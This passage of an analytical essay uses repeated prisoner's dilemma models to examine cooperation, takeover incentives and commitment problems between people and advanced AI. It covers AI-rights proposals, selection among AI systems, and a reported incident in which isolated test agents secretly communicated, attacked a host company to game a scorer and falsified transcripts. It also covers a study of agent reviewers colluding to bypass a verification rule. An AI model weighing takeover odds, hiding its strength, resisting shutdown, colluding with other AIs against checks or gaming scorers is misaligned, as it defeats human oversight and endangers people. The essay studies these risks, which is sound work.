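| Both players know which round is last | Defects in that round, if not before | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The partner is a stranger it won't meet again | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The action labelled "cooperate" hurts both players | Picks the other action | Picks the other action | Picks "cooperate" |

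An agent that cares a little about its partner may still defect if the temptation is large enough, so an experimenter could get a rough measure of its concern by raising the temptation payoff, T, until it defects. Suppose the partner will cooperate and can never retaliate. If the agent defects, it gains T − R and its partner loses R − S, so it cooperates only if it values each of its partner's points at (T − R)/(R − S) or more of its own. With R = 3 and S = 0, that threshold is 1/3 when T is 4, 2/3 when T is 5, and about 0.97 when T is 5.9.

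*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that language models cooperated more when a game was set in a moral context, and earned less as a result. The size of the change varied between models, and none cooperated at an exceptionally high rate.

Affonso ran ten-round games in which the models knew which round was the last. Claude models often kept cooperating in that round, but Gemini 3 Pro never did. In their written reasoning, Claude models still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in the last round, while Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9 and then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect". This makes Gemini's cooperation look instrumental. An experimenter could check whether Claude had overlooked the end of the match by asking it what a purely selfish player would do in the last round. If it answered correctly and still cooperated, an oversight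 would be a less likely explanation.

Gao and Raffo came close to the test with strangers by telling models that their opponents would change. Several models cooperated at high rates, which would be encouraging if it came from concern for strangers, but it could also come from the wording. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. Renaming the actions "Circle" and "Square" made all four models' choices mixed and inconsistent.

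The most relevant test would pair the agent with a weak partner, since people may one day be weak compared with an AI. The experimenter could keep the payoffs fixed and gradually reduce the partner's ability to detect or punish defection. In the earlier example, a purely calculating agent should start defecting once the chance of detection falls below 1/9, while an agent that cared enough about its partner would never defect.

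All of these tests fail if the agent thinks someone outside the game is watching, because it then has a selfish reason to behave well even with a helpless partner. Cannell would avoid this by raising agents that have never heard of computers or simulations. That isn't possible with today's language models, whose training data may include descriptions of these tests.

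## Judging repeated games as a guide to advanced AI

Cooperating with a partner too weak to retaliate is a hard test for an AI, and the standard game leaves it out. In most of the simulations, both players have the same moves and payoffs, and the worst either can do is defect. Five of the game's assumptions are doubtful when one player is an advanced AI.

| The standard game assumes that | Between people and advanced AI |
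|---|---|
| The players have similar power | The AI may start out weaker than the people who run it and end up stronger |
| Neither player can leave or end the match | People can shut the AI down or replace it, and a capable AI might escape or overpower them |
| Each partner stays worth keeping | People may have less to offer as AI improves |
| Each player sees the other's moves | People may be unable to check what the AI has done |
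| Each player has one body | One AI can run as thousands of copies |

### When one player can end the game

At the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 points to each player. Suppose one of them can also try to take over. If it succeeds, the game ends and it gets 60 points. If it fails, it is left with 10. With a chance of success p, trying is worth

60p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 50p,

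which is more than 30 when p is above 0.4. Tit-for-tat can't deter this player, because its retaliation comes in the next round and a successful takeover leaves no next round. Only the risk of failure holds the player back.

The threshold depends on how much the player would lose by ending the partnership.

| Value of continuing to cooperate | Chance of success above which trying pays |
|---|---|
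| 15 points | 10% |
| 30 points | 40% |
| 45 points | 70% |
| 60 points or more | Never |

An AI that expects its owner to replace it soon is near the top of the table. If the chance of another round is only 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 points, and a 10% chance of success is enough.

A longer future makes the partnership safer only if it adds more to the value of cooperating than to the value of taking over. At δ = 0.95, cooperation is worth 60 points, which equals the value of a successful takeover if that value stays fixed. But a successful takeover would probably bring control of resources that keep producing value. Suppose success is worth 6 points a round and failure 1 point a round, which gives the same 60 and 10 points at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.99, cooperation is then worth 300 points, success 600 and failure 100, so the threshold is still a 40% chance of success.

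### Why promises weaken as power shifts

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success today and promises never to try. The promise is easy to keep, because trying is worth only 15 points. If its chance later rises to 50%, trying is worth 35 points, and the promise doesn't change that. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem. Both sides might gain from a binding promise, but the side that is growing stronger has no way to make one.

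The weaker side's future also affects what it does now. Suppose people have the same option and could try to shut the AI down, getting 60 points for success and 10 for failure. If they expected cooperation to last, they would try only if their chance of success were above 40%. But suppose they expect the AI to make its own attempt soon, with a 50% chance of success. They would get nothing if it succeeded and 30 points if it failed, so waiting is worth about 15 points, and they should act now if their chance is above 10%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to act first or to hide how strong it is becoming.

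In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein compare this to the "Thucydides Trap", in which a dominant power attacks a rising one while it still can. They argue that the law could give both sides a reason to hold back.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein start from a game in which people and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so retraining an AI or shutting it down counts.

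| Payoffs (people, AIs) | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The payoffs are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs multiplied by 1,000, but the game can't be repeated once either side has attacked. The model is for "moderately powerful" AIs, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of overpowering people. Salib and Goldstein argue that present law makes the conflict worse because it treats an AI as property. If a company's AI shares 40% of its goals, the company gains by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the law lets it do so.

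An obvious remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted. In the model, people then exploit the AIs and the AIs put up with it, with people getting 3,500 points and the AIs 1,500. The AIs obey because attacking would bring them only 1,000. But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, people and obedient AIs would have only 3,999 to divide. That is too little, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this outcome to leaving the AIs alone. It is also hard to believe that people would uphold the right, since every point it gives the AIs comes from them.

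Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Without a contract, each such exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma in which either side can take what it was promised and give nothing back. A court that awards damages removes the temptation to do so. No court could enforce a contract not to attack, because a successful attacker would leave nobody to sue it. But an attack would also cut off the wealth that ordinary exchanges create. If each exchange is worth 3 points to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have got by attacking.

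This calculation ignores the chance that trade will end for some other reason. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only when the discount is very small. An endless series of 3-point exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 30 points, so no number of exchanges would be enough. Frequent trade can raise δ above 0.9994, since two partners who trade thousands of times a year are very likely to trade again. But splitting one large exchange into a thousand small ones doesn't make it more valuable, so the value of continued trade depends on how much the two sides gain from it in a year and how likely it is to last.

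Trade doesn't remove the danger of mutual fear either. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 points instead of nothing, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Trade that is only slightly better than conquest is a poor guarantee of peace. If trade is worth 5,001 points, a one in 1,000 chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. If trade is worth 10,000, the chance has to be above 83%.

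Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence from human affairs. Research shows that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a group that was rapidly outgrowing its need for the other.

The hardest part of the argument is whether people would remain worth trading with. Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will eventually do every valuable task more efficiently than people. Trade could continue even then because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she still gains by paying an accountant $300 because her half hour is worth $500. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines, since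 people don't need chips to live. But people do use energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let people starve.

In the takeover example, if trade increases the value of cooperating from 30 points to 45, the chance of success at which a takeover becomes worthwhile rises from 40% to 70%. This helps only if the AI's own chance of success doesn't rise as fast. If an AI used its earnings to raise its chance from 30% to 75%, it would pass the new threshold, and trade would have made it more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems. They also note that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines as long as the courts are strong enough to collect them.

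### Selection among many AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers a population of AIs instead of a single player weighing its options. No individual AI in this population has to plan a takeover. Companies and armed forces will use many different systems, copy the ones that work and drop the others. Hendrycks argues that this is enough for natural selection, and that it will tend to favour selfish systems. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better. AI generations could also pass in minutes instead of decades.

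The takeover example shows when selection would have this effect. Suppose many AIs each deal with a separate group of people and leave copies in proportion to the points they earn. Some always cooperate and others always try to take over. If half of the takeover attempts succeed, the AIs that make them average 35 points and the cooperators average 30. Starting from 1% of the population, the takeover AIs would outnumber the cooperators after about 30 generations. If only 30% of attempts succeed, the takeover AIs average 25 points and die out. Selection can therefore favour cooperation with people, but only while people are valuable enough as partners or attacks are risky enough.

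Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind human altruism would work between people and AIs. Kin selection is the clearest case, since an AI shares no genes with the people it deals with. Reciprocity can work between strangers, but only while each side has something to offer the other. Salib and Goldstein's proposal also depends on this condition.

For now, though, people choose which AIs to copy, and they could choose the trustworthy ones. Hendrycks argues that competition will weaken this control. A company whose AI has run its advertising well for a year will be tempted to stop checking its work, and rivals that keep checking will fall behind. This is plausible, but he supports it mainly with general reasoning and an imagined story that he calls speculative. He doesn't establish how strong the pressure would be or how much regulation could reduce it. He himself proposes designing AIs'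 motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense as selfish. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well is selfish, even if it was only being helpful. Such an AI could cooperate in every round of a repeated game while people steadily lost control. Contracts might prevent a violent takeover and still allow that loss of control.

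### Copies of the same system

In the standard game, each player is a separate individual with its own score. Two copies of an AI may instead want the same result. If each cares about their combined points, the dilemma disappears and the copies can cooperate without any threat of retaliation. The dilemma also disappeared under Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward.

Copies could also cooperate because they reason alike. Two identical programs in identical situations will usually make the same move, so they will usually either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 point each. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives each program a reason to cooperate, but a system that thought it did would cooperate with its copies even in a single round, and might still defect against a person. Recognising a copy needn't be difficult, since even small automata evolved handshakes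 to do it.

None of this guarantees cooperation, because copies working for different users may have conflicting aims. But when copies share a goal and can coordinate, Salib and Goldstein would treat even millions of them as one decision-maker. Suppose two AIs would each have a 25% chance of taking over alone, and a 50% chance together. Alone, neither has a reason to try, because 25% is below the 40% threshold. If they have the same goal, they don't need to divide the prize, so their 50% chance together is enough to pass it.

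Cooperation among AIs can make people less safe. It is a particular problem when developers use one AI to check another's work, since the check depends on the two not colluding. A high rate of cooperation in a tournament between AIs does not show whose interests the cooperation serves.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them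 took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, so they shared the goal of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for what they called the "collective".

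Direct reciprocity is a poor explanation for this last behaviour, because nobody can repay an agent whose run has ended. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes one agent that at first questioned whether to give up its remaining time. Others kept encouraging it until it agreed. The sociologist Or Rubin, of Tel Aviv University, suggests three explanations:

- Training has made AI systems agreeable, so they give in to repeated requests.
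- They have learned from human writing, which is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice.
- Some training rewards a group of agents for reaching a shared objective, even if one of them loses by it.

Rubin stresses that these are hypotheses and that more than one could be true. Experiments might help separate them. An agreeable agent should also give way to requests from agents whose goals conflict with its own, whereas an agent trained to pursue shared objectives should refuse. If human writing is responsible, the behavior might change when the same choice is described without words such as "collective". The sacrifices may also have been smaller than they look. METR notes that some of the agents that took these risks already believed the scorer would disqualify them, so they would have had little left to lose.

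The incident shows how badly the assumption of visible moves can fail, since a person playing tit-for-tat can't answer a defection that is missing from the record. METR's investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, although only on a small scale. The incident doesn't show that identical copies cooperate better than different systems, because OpenAI ran the tests with several models.

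### Collusion that needs a memory

A controlled experiment shows more clearly how agents come to break rules together. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), in which Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang had pairs of agents complete ten tasks in a row and review each other's work. Both agents earned points whenever a verdict was correct, but an agent was supposed to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete record of it. The researchers made the records too long to send, so following the rule meant rejecting everything and earning nothing.

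Across ten models, agents colluded in about 94% of the sequences, and both agents broke the rule in 66% of all rounds. Some pairs openly agreed to break it. In others, one agent broke it first and its partner followed, or both started without discussing it.

Calling this "collusion" may overstate it. The agents had solved 85% to 94% of the tasks correctly, so approving the work usually gave the right answer. When the researchers rewarded approval whether or not it was correct, the collusion rate for one model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, fell from 72% to zero. That model, at least, seems to have broken the rule only when it could justify doing so as a way to reach accurate verdicts. Still, the agents broke a rule that was meant to ensure nobody had to take an agent's word for its work.

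Because the rewards were shared, the two agents weren't in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. But their collusion, like reciprocity, depended on memory, and it disappeared completely when the researchers erased the agents' memory. Developers who want one AI to check another could therefore change the pairings often and keep the agents from remembering past partners. This would also prevent useful cooperation that depends on a shared history, and it would do little to stop agents that cooperate because they already have the same goal.

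### How people treat artificial partners

Peace between people and AIs also depends on what people do. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory with either another person or an artificial agent. In single-round games, the type of partner made no difference. In repeated games with a fixed number of rounds, participants were less likely to cooperate with the artificial agent.

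The researchers also measured what participants expected their partners to do, which helps to explain the result. Someone who defects because they expect defection is protecting themselves. But some participants defected while expecting their partner to cooperate, and they were more likely to do this to an artificial agent than to a person, even though the agent was playing on behalf of a human who would lose as a result.

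Other experiments suggest that this depends on the setting. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 people play games with no fixed end against GPT-5.2, and let them chat with it either before every round or only before the first round of each match. Cooperation with the AI was high. Communication, the uncertain ending and a more capable partner could each explain why this result differs from that of Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues. The comparison with human pairs is also weaker, because the data on human pairs came from an earlier study. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that people's cooperation with learning algorithms depended on the algorithm's type and strategy, so people may not have a general attitude to artificial partners.

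If people do exploit AIs that they expect to cooperate, they also reduce what those AIs would lose by ending the partnership. Suppose people defect every second round against an AI that always cooperates. The AI then averages 1.5 points a round, so at δ = 0.9 cooperating is worth 15 points to it instead of 30. In the takeover example, an attempt becomes worthwhile for the AI at a 10% chance of success instead of 40%.
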